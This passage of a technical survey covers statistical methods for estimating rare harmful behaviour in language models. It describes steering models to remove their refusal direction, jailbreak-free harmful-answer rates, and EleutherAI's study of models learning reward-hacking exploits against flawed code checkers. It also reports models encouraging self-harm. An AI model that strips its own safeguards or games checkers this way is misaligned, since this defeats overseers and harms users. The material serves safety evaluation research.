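This cannot represent combinations, such as a target token that appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical. The *Metropolis–Hastings* method instead multiplies the probability of each whole prompt by exp(logit/*T*). The resulting distribution cannot be sampled directly, so the method takes a random walk through the space of prompts. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to their reweighted probabilities in the long run. The weights require a normalising constant, which the method estimates from the same walk, so the final estimate is not exactly unbiased.

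Wu and Hilton tested both methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight prompt distributions. They obtained reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and distribution, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup>. Each method could use roughly 65,000 model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would not be likely to find even the most common of these tokens. The table converts each method's average squared error on a logarithmic scale into a typical factor of error.

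| Model | Best constant guess | Independent token gradients | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 12.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 13.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Both methods also beat an alternative that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. The gradient method got worse as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. The results varied a lot with the prompts, and on Spanish text the gradient method did best even with four layers. A user should expect larger errors than these, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known answers for other tokens.

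*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (2026) has since added "delayed acceptance" to the Metropolis–Hastings method. In general, delayed acceptance screens each suggested step with a faster approximation before running the full calculation. The bigger change since 2024 is that newer methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model that samples its tokens will produce a whole response of a given kind.

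### Angell and colleagues: steering a model towards harm

Angell and colleagues published the most realistic test of this kind in April 2026. The table gives their full comparison of one greedy answer with 10,000 ordinary samples for each of 313 StrongREJECT queries, without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training).

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
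|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when each query was sampled fewer times, but to more queries with over 1,000 samples per query.

To estimate these rates with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs and needs no training. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its activations over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space associated with refusing. They used further instructions to choose the best layer and token position for computing it. During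 generation, they removed a fraction of each activation's component along this direction, at every layer and every token. Removing the whole component nearly eliminates refusals. For importance sampling they often removed only part of it, because the importance weights vary widely when the steered model is too different from the target.

Two further adjustments keep the proposal near the target. At each token, the proposal mixes the steered model's probabilities with the target's, giving the target a share *α*. This caps each token's ratio *P*/*Q* at 1/*α*, or 10 when *α* = 0.1, though the product over a long response can still be enormous. The proposal can also switch back to the target model after a set number of tokens. Every later token then has a ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on the tokens before the switch. Switching suits failures that depend largely on the first few words,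 for example on whether an answer begins by complying or refusing.

### Choosing a proposal by the cross-entropy method

The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point together define a family of proposals *Q*<sub>*φ*</sub>, one for each setting *φ*. The *cross-entropy method* selects the member closest to the ideal proposal *Q*\*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ *Q*\*(*x*) log(*Q*\*(*x*)/*Q*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*x*)).

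Only the part containing log *Q*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*x*) depends on the setting. Substituting *Q*\*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*)/*p* and dropping the constant factor 1/*p* leaves

−Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) log *Q*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*x*),

which is an average under the target model, so importance sampling can estimate it too. Angell and colleagues drew rollouts from randomly chosen settings, judged and weighted them, and calculated

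−(1/*k*) Σ *w*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)*h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) log *Q*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

over the *k* rollouts for each setting on a grid. The lowest score wins. In other words, the method prefers the setting that gives the highest probability to the failures already found, after weighting each by its importance. Scoring another setting takes one pass of the model over each existing rollout and no new sampling. They did this on 10% of the queries and then used one proposal for all of them. For all five models, the selected proposal had a lower error than the alternatives they tried with other steering strengths.

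However, the proposal with the lowest cross-entropy doesn't always have the lowest variance. In the worked example, a proposal that writes the two emails with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 needs 25 rollouts for a 20% relative error. One that writes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.02 has a slightly lower cross-entropy (1.191 against 1.194, after dividing by *p*) but needs 52 rollouts for the same error. The second proposal rarely writes the "refund" email, and this increases the cross-entropy less severely than the variance because cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability.

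The method also needs some rollouts to fail before it can work. *Iterative Unalignment* tried a classical version on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, to estimate how often particular rare tokens appear, without first steering the model towards producing them. After 300 rounds of 128 rollouts, two tokens with rates of 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and 1.8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> each appeared once in 64,000 fresh samples, so the proposals were barely more useful than the original model.

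### How much it saved

With 1,000 rollouts per query from the selected proposal, Angell and colleagues got estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain rollouts. They report that the method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for rates around 10<sup>-4</sup>. The factors of 10 and 20 correspond to comparing 1,000 and 500 samples with a reference of 10,000, so the possible reduction could be larger.

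The same reference limits how low a rate the comparison can test. At a rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>, 10,000 plain rollouts contain one failure on average, and Angell and colleagues excluded queries for which the plain rollouts contained no failures. A query with a true rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> therefore had only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it was, the reference overstated its rate at least tenfold. The comparison does not check estimates such as the 5.0 × 10<sup>-12</sup> for Phi-4 on the gender query.

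They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 ordinary questions for each behaviour. One sycophancy question asked the model to agree that nine-to-five schedules are outdated, and one hallucination question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. They derived the steering direction from the difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't, and this time they added it to the activations instead of removing it. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the behaviour, and an answer counted if it scored at least 50 on both.

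Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. The theory predicts this, because plain sampling becomes less accurate as *p* falls, while a good proposal's failure rate need not fall with it. However, the test was small, with 20 questions per behaviour, and Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because a typical prompt would produce too few failures to check the estimates.

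The method did worse in tests by Liu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own method. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with five runs of 1,024 rollouts for each of three StrongREJECT categories.

| Category | Rate from plain sampling | Proposal's failure rate | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 44% |
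| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% |

In two of the three categories, the proposal failed less often than the target model, so importance sampling offered no advantage. For disinformation, a plain sample of 1,024 rollouts would typically have estimated the rate to within 19% of its true value. The results are better evidence of how easily someone can end up with a poor proposal than of what a well-tuned one can do. These rates are also high enough to measure directly.

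Their other test, on a small story-writing model, shows that widely varying weights can make importance sampling noisier than plain sampling. The test estimated the rate of toxic stories, which was 1.24 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, using 14,336 rollouts per run. About 45% of the proposal's stories were toxic, but over 40 runs the estimates had a standard deviation of three times the true rate, compared with 2.4 times for plain sampling. By the formula above, the larger figure implies a relative variance of about 58,000 among the weights. Importance sampling was still more informative in one respect, because only 11% of its runs returned zero, compared with an expected 84% for plain sampling.

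### Training the proposal

*Iterative Unalignment* trains a copy of the original model to fail, rather than steering a fixed model. Training needs no examples of failures because it uses a *surrogate*, a smooth quantity that should rise as failures become more likely, such as the average log-probability of a forbidden word. A penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the copy from concentrating on a few easy failures, and the penalty's strength is adjusted during training based on how much the importance weights vary.

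To check estimates of rates as low as 10<sup>-9</sup>, the experiments mostly used events whose probabilities are easy to calculate precisely. One was a given token appearing anywhere in a 50-token continuation by GPT-2 Small. At each step, the model gives the probability that this token comes next, so every rollout yields information about the rate even if the token never appears. For tokens with rates between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-7</sup>, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 rollouts to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the trained proposal reduced total computing time by a factor of about 950.

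These savings are much larger than Angell and colleagues', but the events were also much rarer. Training each proposal took 38,400 rollouts, and each proposal worked for only one event. When the event was three given words appearing in order within ten tokens, the method used more computing time than plain sampling if the event's rate was 10<sup>-4</sup>, but it was 1.4 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and 35 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. When the three words could appear in any order, the proposal had more failure modes to cover and the gains were smaller, reaching 11 times at 3.7 × 10<sup>-6</sup>.

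Adjusting the model's weights also worked better than training a single vector to add to its activations, especially for longer continuations and tighter accuracy targets, which suggests that simple steering may limit how good a proposal can be. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses random walks through the space of responses, which don't need a proposal model. In the same tests, however, this method found no failures for the three events with rates below 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>.

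None of these events required judging the meaning of a response. For realistic failures, a tester would have to invent a surrogate. The paper suggests using a step that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is an agent deleting data without permission. A surrogate that also covers harmless cases mainly wastes rollouts, while one that leaves out some failures can make the proposal less likely to produce them.

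### What a tester needs

Importance sampling requires the probability of every token in a rollout under both models. These must be the probabilities the models actually sample from, after applying any temperature setting or rule that removes unlikely tokens. If the proposal's settings remove a token the target might use in a failure, the estimate is biased. Small numerical errors also accumulate. A consistent error of 0.001 in each token's log-ratio changes the weight of a 1,000-token rollout by a factor of *e*.

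Calculating the probabilities takes little time compared with generating text, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished response at once. In *Iterative Unalignment*, a weighted rollout took 10% to 14% longer than a plain one. Mixing two models takes more compute, since both have to run at every token.

Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read the replies can't use it. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to make an unsafe proposal. The proposal could then be the target model with an added instruction to comply, and the tester would need only token probabilities, though a service that returns only text doesn't provide them.

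The hardest requirement is that the proposal should fail in the same ways as the target. Angell and colleagues print a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B that explains how to make a fake passport, but only after warning that doing so is illegal and that the information is for educational purposes. A proposal with its refusals switched off might give the instructions without the warning. If it almost never wrote the warning, its rollouts would rarely include the target's typical failure, and most estimates would be too low even though the proposal failed constantly.

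## Telling when importance sampling reports too low a rate

Importance sampling is unbiased, so the average of its estimates approaches the true rate over many runs, but a tester usually runs it once. A single run can give an estimate that is far too low if the proposal rarely produces the target's most common kind of failure. The few runs that include such a failure give it a very large weight, which pulls the average up to the true rate.

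Suppose that when the target model complies with the request for a deceptive email, nine times in ten it first warns that sending the email would be illegal, and otherwise it just writes the email. The tester's proposal often complies but almost never gives the warning.

| Response | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.99999 | about 0.5 | about 2 |
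| Email without a warning | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.5 | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Email after a warning | 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.9 |

The expected estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> + 10<sup>-5</sup> × 0.9 = 10<sup>-5</sup>, which is correct. But 99% of runs of 1,000 rollouts contain no email with a warning, and their estimates are about 10<sup>-6</sup>, ten times too low. Nearly all the other runs contain exactly one, which adds 0.9/1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 9 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, 90 times too high. Reducing the relative error to 20% would take 2 million rollouts, almost as many as the 2.5 million that plain sampling needs.

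Long responses can have the same effect even when the failures don't fall into distinct modes. If each token's probability ratio fluctuates by 10%, as in the earlier calculation, then at 1,000 tokens half of the average weight comes from about one failure in 1,300. At 2,000 tokens, half comes from about one in 260,000. A sample with far fewer failures than that will usually give too low a rate.

### EleutherAI's test on reward hacking

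A model reward hacks when it finds a way to earn reward in training without doing the task. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether importance sampling could measure reward hacking while it was still too rare to observe. The tasks were coding problems with deliberately flawed automatic checkers. One checker skipped all its tests if the submitted code contained a certain phrase. Each prompt included a hint about the flaw. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed a sound one.

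EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of 14 kinds of exploit and saved copies (checkpoints) during training. It then measured how often each checkpoint used kinds of exploit that were not in the training examples.

To build the proposal distribution, EleutherAI trained a second copy of the model, the "donor", on exploits of the test problems. The training examples contained no reasoning, so the donor's reasoning stayed fairly natural, though it often led to an exploit. EleutherAI took the first few words of that reasoning and had the model under test continue from them. The importance weight is therefore the probability of those opening words under the model under test divided by their probability under the donor.

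To check the estimates, EleutherAI also drew 64 plain rollouts per problem at the first five checkpoints and three per problem at the last three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate | Estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10<sup>-9</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 0.017 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 0.00001 |
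| 25 | 3.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1.1% | 0.028 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 35% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 44% | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 61% | 1.7 |

The first measured rate comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% interval is 2.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 7.2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, and even the lower end is 8,000 times the importance sampling estimate. The early estimates were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose by 50%. Each early estimate typically depended on between one and ten successful exploits with very different weights.

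The last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The formula allows this because a few very large weights can push the estimate above 1. As a shortcut, EleutherAI used only openings from rollouts in which the donor exploited the flaw, but weighted them as if it had used all the donor's rollouts. On the problems it checked, this changed the weights by no more than about a quarter, too little to explain an estimate nearly four times too high. An error is harder to notice in an estimate of 3.0 × 10<sup>-9</sup> than in one of 1.4, because 3.0 × 10<sup>-9</sup> is a possible rate and looks like good news.

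To find the cause of the low estimates, EleutherAI took plain rollouts that contained exploits and searched their reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44 this had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. So most early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning leading to code that happened to benefit from the flaw. The donor's openings pushed the model towards deliberate exploits from the first words, and the estimates missed most of the accidental ones. They did so even though the main analysis left out two kinds of exploit that often came from poor code.

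Four other kinds of exploit, mostly more complicated, didn't appear in plain rollouts until checkpoint 25. Their estimated rate was then 8.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, close to the measured 9.9 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, but at checkpoint 44 the estimate was only a fifth of the measured rate. The accuracy of the estimates before checkpoint 25 is unknown, because finding no exploits in roughly 4,000 plain rollouts shows only that the rate was probably below one in 1,300.

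The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line through the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would later use a given kind of exploit in more than 10% of rollouts. The slope was steeper in all six cases that passed 10% than in any of the ten that did not. When the openings came from an unrelated donor, Qwen 3 8B, and each case that passed 10% was paired with each that did not, the case that passed had the steeper slope in 82% of pairs. With openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 52%, about chance. The trend may have worked because the estimates tracked deliberate exploits, which later became the main kind.

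EleutherAI considers this prediction task too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the task was mostly to identify which model had been trained on exploits. The study also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples. That made learning more predictable than in a real reinforcement-learning run, where a model may discover exploits that nobody has examples of. EleutherAI doubts that the method could help train exploits away, because it so often fails to generate the most likely ones.

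### What the weights reveal

Testers can check in several ways whether a set of weights looks trustworthy. The table shows the results of some of these checks on the two-way email example, with 1,000 rollouts per run.

| Quantity | 99 runs in 100: no email with a warning | About 1 run in 100: one such email | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> |
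| Estimated relative error | 3% | 100% | 900% |
| Effective sample size | 500 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Largest weight's share of the estimate | 0.2% | 99.9% | – |
| Average weight, refusals included | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

In a typical run, every check looks excellent, but the estimate is ten times too low. The checks show a problem only in the rare run that finds the missing kind of failure, which gets a huge weight. If the tester discards that weight as an outlier, the estimate will be too low again.

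The *effective sample size* is (Σ*w*)<sup>2</sup>/Σ*w*<sup>2</sup>, summed here over the failures. It is the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-squared divergence between target and proposal, which measures how widely the weights vary. However, the tester has to calculate it from the weights in the sample, which can be nearly equal because the sample missed the failures with very different weights. A low value still shows that an estimate is imprecise. For EleutherAI's early estimates, the value was typically ten at most, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of failures. But it wouldn't have shown that these estimates were between 60 and nearly 100,000 times too low.

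The estimated standard error has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that for any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, at which the estimated variance will probably fall within that tolerance. Since some problems need far larger samples than others, a small estimated variance can't show that the sample is large enough. In one of their examples, the proposal tosses 100 fair coins and the target tosses 100 coins that land heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, but it did not reflect the actual error.

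They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size once this average is below a threshold such as 1%. On the coin example, this test correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. But they also show that it can fail when the proposal picks evenly among *N* points and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that point, all the weights are equal and the largest share is tiny.

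The tester can also check how slowly the largest weights tail off by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to them and examining its shape parameter, *k*. If *k* is above 0.5, the fitted distribution has infinite variance, and statisticians commonly distrust estimates with *k* above about 0.7. This check is useful for long responses, where a sample usually contains some moderately large weights that are evidence of larger ones. In the email example, the failures in a typical run all have the same weight, so there is no tail to fit.

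The average of all the weights, including those for refusals, should be 1. An average clearly different from 1 would reveal a mistake in the probabilities or a large gap in the proposal's coverage, but this check can't reveal that the proposal misses a kind of failure whose total probability is 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup>.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that importance sampling needs roughly e<sup>*D*</sup> rollouts for an accurate estimate, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal *Q*\* and the actual proposal *Q*, which the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. With far fewer rollouts, the estimate will probably be too low. In the email example, *D* is 10.1 and e<sup>*D*</sup> is about 24,000, so 1,000 rollouts are too few. The rule is only rough when log(*Q*\*/*Q*) varies a lot between failures, as it does here, where an email with a warning appears on average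 once in 100,000 rollouts. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that *D* can be finite even when the variance is infinite, because taking logarithms dampens the effect of rare, very large weights.

*D* is an average over the target's own failures, which the tester lacks. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that estimating *D* from the proposal's samples instead is likely to mislead in the same way as the estimated variance. No calculation on the weights can detect a failure mode that the proposal never produced.

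### Comparing with other proposals and with real failures

If two proposals give very different estimates of the same rate, at least one has poor coverage, and the higher estimate is more often the better one. Agreement is weaker evidence of good coverage, because different proposals can miss the same failures. All three of EleutherAI's sources of opening words supplied reasoning that encouraged exploits, so none was well suited to finding accidental exploits.

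A tester can mix proposals instead of comparing them. Suppose each of *k* proposals supplies an equal share of the rollouts, and the tester weights each rollout by dividing the model's probability of producing it by the average of the proposals' probabilities. No rollout's weight is then more than *k* times the smallest weight that any single proposal would give it. One proposal that covers a failure mode well is therefore enough to limit the weights of that mode's rollouts.

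In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures against real failures. They drew a billion responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and searched them for behaviours that a simple text pattern can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. This gave them 21 tasks with known rates between 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-1</sup>, and hundreds of failures for each. They used these failures to calculate how much probability a proposal gives to the target's failures, which can't be calculated from the proposal's output alone. A mixture of up to 16 prompts covered the failures better than the best single prompt. Proposals closer to the target's failures also gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates.

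No method matched the target's failures closely while using little compute. In one task, the model swears at a rate of 5.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> when someone asks what "get sandbagged" means. The proposal made by choosing the best of many prompts had a divergence of 25.1 from the target's failures. Taken at face value, the exponential rule would require at least 80 billion rollouts, while plain sampling needs about 440,000 for a 20% relative error. However, the average divergence could be just as high if the proposal covered half the failures well and the rest hardly at all, and the estimate would then be only a factor of two too low. The steered proposal did even worse and produced gibberish that contained the swear word. Fine-tuning on real failures reduced the divergence to 3.1 but took 3.7 million model calls, mostly to find those failures.

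A tester with only one or two real failures can still use them to check coverage, because a response's weight can be calculated even if the proposal didn't produce it. In the email example, a failure drawn from the target has a 90% chance of including the warning. A failure with the warning would have a weight of 0.9, which is 450,000 times the weight of every failure in a typical run, so the gap would be obvious. At a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, finding one failure takes 100,000 plain rollouts on average, far fewer than measuring the rate would take. However, checking one failure doesn't show whether the proposal covers other failure modes.

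### Reading the estimate as a lower bound

An importance-sampling estimate can give a lower bound on the true rate, even when coverage is poor. The estimate is never negative, and its average is the true rate, or less if the proposal can't produce some failures. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the rate, provided the judge makes no false positives. For example, EleutherAI's impossible estimate of 1.4 at checkpoint 76 gives a lower bound of 7%, which is below the measured 35%. No corresponding factor turns the estimate into an upper bound, so a low estimate is not evidence that the true rate is low.

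*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) computes a lower bound that holds with certainty. The method steers the model towards harmful responses, then adds up the exact probabilities that the original model assigns to each distinct harmful response it finds. This total can't exceed the true rate, however badly the steering works. To make the total grow faster, the method assumes that once the beginning of a response is harmful, every continuation is harmful too, so it can count the probability of the beginning instead of each full response. The bound can still be far too low if the model has very many ways to phrase a harmful answer.

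Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the *propensity bound* (PRBO) in 2025. Let *r* be the proposal's failure rate and *w* the weight of one of its failures. The target's failure rate *p* equals *r* times the average of *w* over those failures. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log *p* = log *r* + log E[*w*] ≥ log *r* + E[log *w*].

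The right-hand side is the bound. Xun and colleagues, who use it to choose between proposals, show that it equals log *p* minus the divergence

Σ *Q*<sub>F</sub>(*x*) log(*Q*<sub>F</sub>(*x*)/*Q*\*(*x*)),

where *Q*<sub>F</sub> is the distribution of the proposal's failures. This divergence is an average over the proposal's failures instead of the target's, so the proposal's rollouts are enough to estimate the bound. Among proposals with enough failures, the one with the highest bound is the one whose failures are most typical of the target. Of the four ways of choosing a prompt that Xun and colleagues compared, a version of this score worked best.

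In the email example, the bound is about 10<sup>-6</sup>, a tenth of the true rate. The estimated bound is much more stable than the ordinary estimate. If a run happens to include one email with a warning, the ordinary estimate jumps 900-fold, while the estimated bound rises by about 3%, because the logarithm greatly reduces the effect of a single huge weight.

A stable bound can be correct but too far below the true rate to be useful as a measurement. For the prompt-based proposal in the swearing task, the divergence in this direction was 25.2, so the bound would be about 6 × 10<sup>-16</sup> for a behaviour with a rate of 5.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

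Transluce mainly used the bound to search for dangerous prompts, training "investigator" models by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025), by Transluce's co-founder, explains that rewarding an investigator only when the target misbehaves gives it very little to learn from if the behaviour is rare. The bound gives a smoother reward because it can rise as a prompt makes the behaviour more likely, even while plain rollouts show no failures. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers page, the targets were Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the investigators found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case, Qwen advised a user who seemed anxious and depressed to injure themselves. Schwettmann notes that such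 a search doesn't show how likely these situations are in real use, and that estimating that would take data from real users or realistic simulations of them.

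## Reaching rare failures through intermediate levels: multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* can draw every sample from the target model itself, whereas importance sampling needs a substitute model that fails in the same ways as the target. The tester pauses at intermediate stages, drops most of the samples that seem far from failing, and copies the ones that seem closest. This requires a *progress score*, a number that estimates how close a prompt, partial response or internal state is to the behaviour.

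### A tiny probability as a product of larger ones

Suppose the tester defines a series of increasingly demanding levels, the last of which is the failure itself, and every failure has to pass all of them. The behaviour rate is then

*p* = P(pass level 1) × P(pass level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the level before).

A rate of 10<sup>-6</sup> could be the product of six probabilities of 0.1. The tester draws *N* samples, and about a tenth of them pass level 1. The tester discards the rest, copies each survivor about ten times to get back to *N* samples, and lets the copies develop in different ways. About a tenth of those pass level 2, and the tester repeats the process through level 6. The estimate is the product of the six observed fractions.

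Each fraction is a plain-sampling estimate of 0.1, so its relative variance (the square of its relative error) is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1*N*) = 9/*N*. If the six fractions are independent and their errors are small, their relative variances add up to 54/*N*. Setting this equal to 0.2<sup>2</sup> gives *N* = 1,350, or about 8,000 samples over the six levels, compared with 25 million for plain sampling.

| Levels | Chance of passing each | Relative variance | Samples for 20% relative error |
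|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup>/*N* | 25 million |
| 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1,998/*N* | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 297/*N* | 22,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 54/*N* | 8,100 |
| 20 | about 0.5 | 20/*N* | 10,000 |

One intermediate level already reduces the number of samples needed 250-fold. The number is lowest when the chance of passing each level is about 0.2, but that takes only 9% fewer samples than a chance of 0.1. With a chance of 0.1, the total is 225 × (log<sub>10</sub> *p*)<sup>2</sup> samples, where *p* is the failure rate, so it grows slowly as failures become rarer. At a rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> it is about 18,000 samples, compared with 25 billion for plain sampling.

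These figures assume that the samples at each level are independent. Copies of one survivor start out identical, so they tend to reach or miss the next level together. If this correlation quadruples the variance at every level, the tester needs four times as many samples, or about 32,000. In a worse case, ten copies might give no more information than one independent sample. Levels 2 to 6 would then contribute 90/*N* each instead of 9/*N*, bringing the total to 459/*N*, and a 20% relative error would take about 69,000 samples, which is still 360 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

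### Choosing the levels and the progress score

A tester can fix the levels in advance, but this is risky if they don't know how the scores are distributed. If only one sample in 10,000 passes some level, a run with 1,350 samples per level will probably end there with an estimate of zero.

Adaptive levels avoid this. The tester scores the current samples and sets each threshold so that the top tenth pass. Chance then affects where the thresholds fall, how many levels the run needs and how many samples pass the last one. Using the same samples to set a threshold and to estimate the chance of passing it can bias the result. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts this bias at the order of 1/*N*. The standard error shrinks only as 1/√*N*, so with many samples the bias matters less than the noise. A tester can remove the bias by choosing the levels in a pilot run and keeping them fixed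 in a fresh run.

A poor progress score usually just makes the estimate noisier, but it can also bias the estimate if failures can bypass a level. In the earlier example, the model writes the deceptive email without a warning at a rate of 10<sup>-6</sup> and after a warning at 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. If the tester scores the opening words for compliance and discards every response that opens with a warning, the estimate will settle at 10<sup>-6</sup>, ten times too low, however many samples the tester draws. This bias cannot occur if the score at every level is the quantity that defines the failure, such as response length when the failure is an excessively long response, or if the method keeps some of the low-scoring samples and weights them correctly.

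### Splitting partial responses: the weighted ensemble

Liu and colleagues keep the low-scoring samples. Their October 2026 method adapts the *weighted ensemble*, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. It maintains *N* partial responses with weights that always add up to 1.

1. Start with *N* empty responses, each with weight 1/*N*.
2. Extend every response to the next checkpoint by sampling tokens from the target model. The weights stay the same.
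3. Group the partial responses into bins by progress score.
4. Add up the weight in each occupied bin and decide how many copies the bin will get, with at least one per bin and *N* in total. Liu and colleagues give each occupied bin about the same number.
5. Within each bin, draw that many copies with replacement, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
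6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint, then finish the responses and add up the weights of those that the judge counts as failures.

Suppose a model begins to comply in 1% of responses, and 5% of those become harmful, so the failure rate is 1 in 2,000. At the first checkpoint, a run with 1,000 partial responses might have 990 refusals and 10 compliant openings. The method turns these into 500 refusals with a total weight of 0.99 and 500 compliant openings with a total weight of 0.01, so each compliant opening has a weight of 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. If 25 of the compliant openings end in harm, the estimate is 25 × 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, which is the true rate. If all compliant openings are equally dangerous, the relative error of such a run is about 37%, compared with 141% for 1,000 plain rollouts.

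The estimate is unbiased whatever the bins are. To prove this, let *ψ* be the probability that a given partial response ends in failure, and let *S* be the sum of each response's weight times its *ψ*. At the start every response is empty, so *ψ* = *p* for all of them and *S* = *p*. Sampling more tokens from the target changes *ψ* in individual cases but leaves its average the same. For the copying step, take a bin with total weight *W* that gets *n* copies. Each copy has weight *W*/*n* and comes from response *i* with probability *w<sub>i</sub>*/*W*, so the expected contribution of all the copies is

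*n* × (*W*/*n*) × Σ (*w<sub>i</sub>*/*W*)*ψ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>ψ<sub>i</sub>*,

which is what the bin contributed before. The expected value of *S* therefore never changes. At the end *ψ* is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, so *S* is the estimate, and its average is *p*. The argument allows the tester to change the bins during a run, provided each choice uses only what has happened so far.

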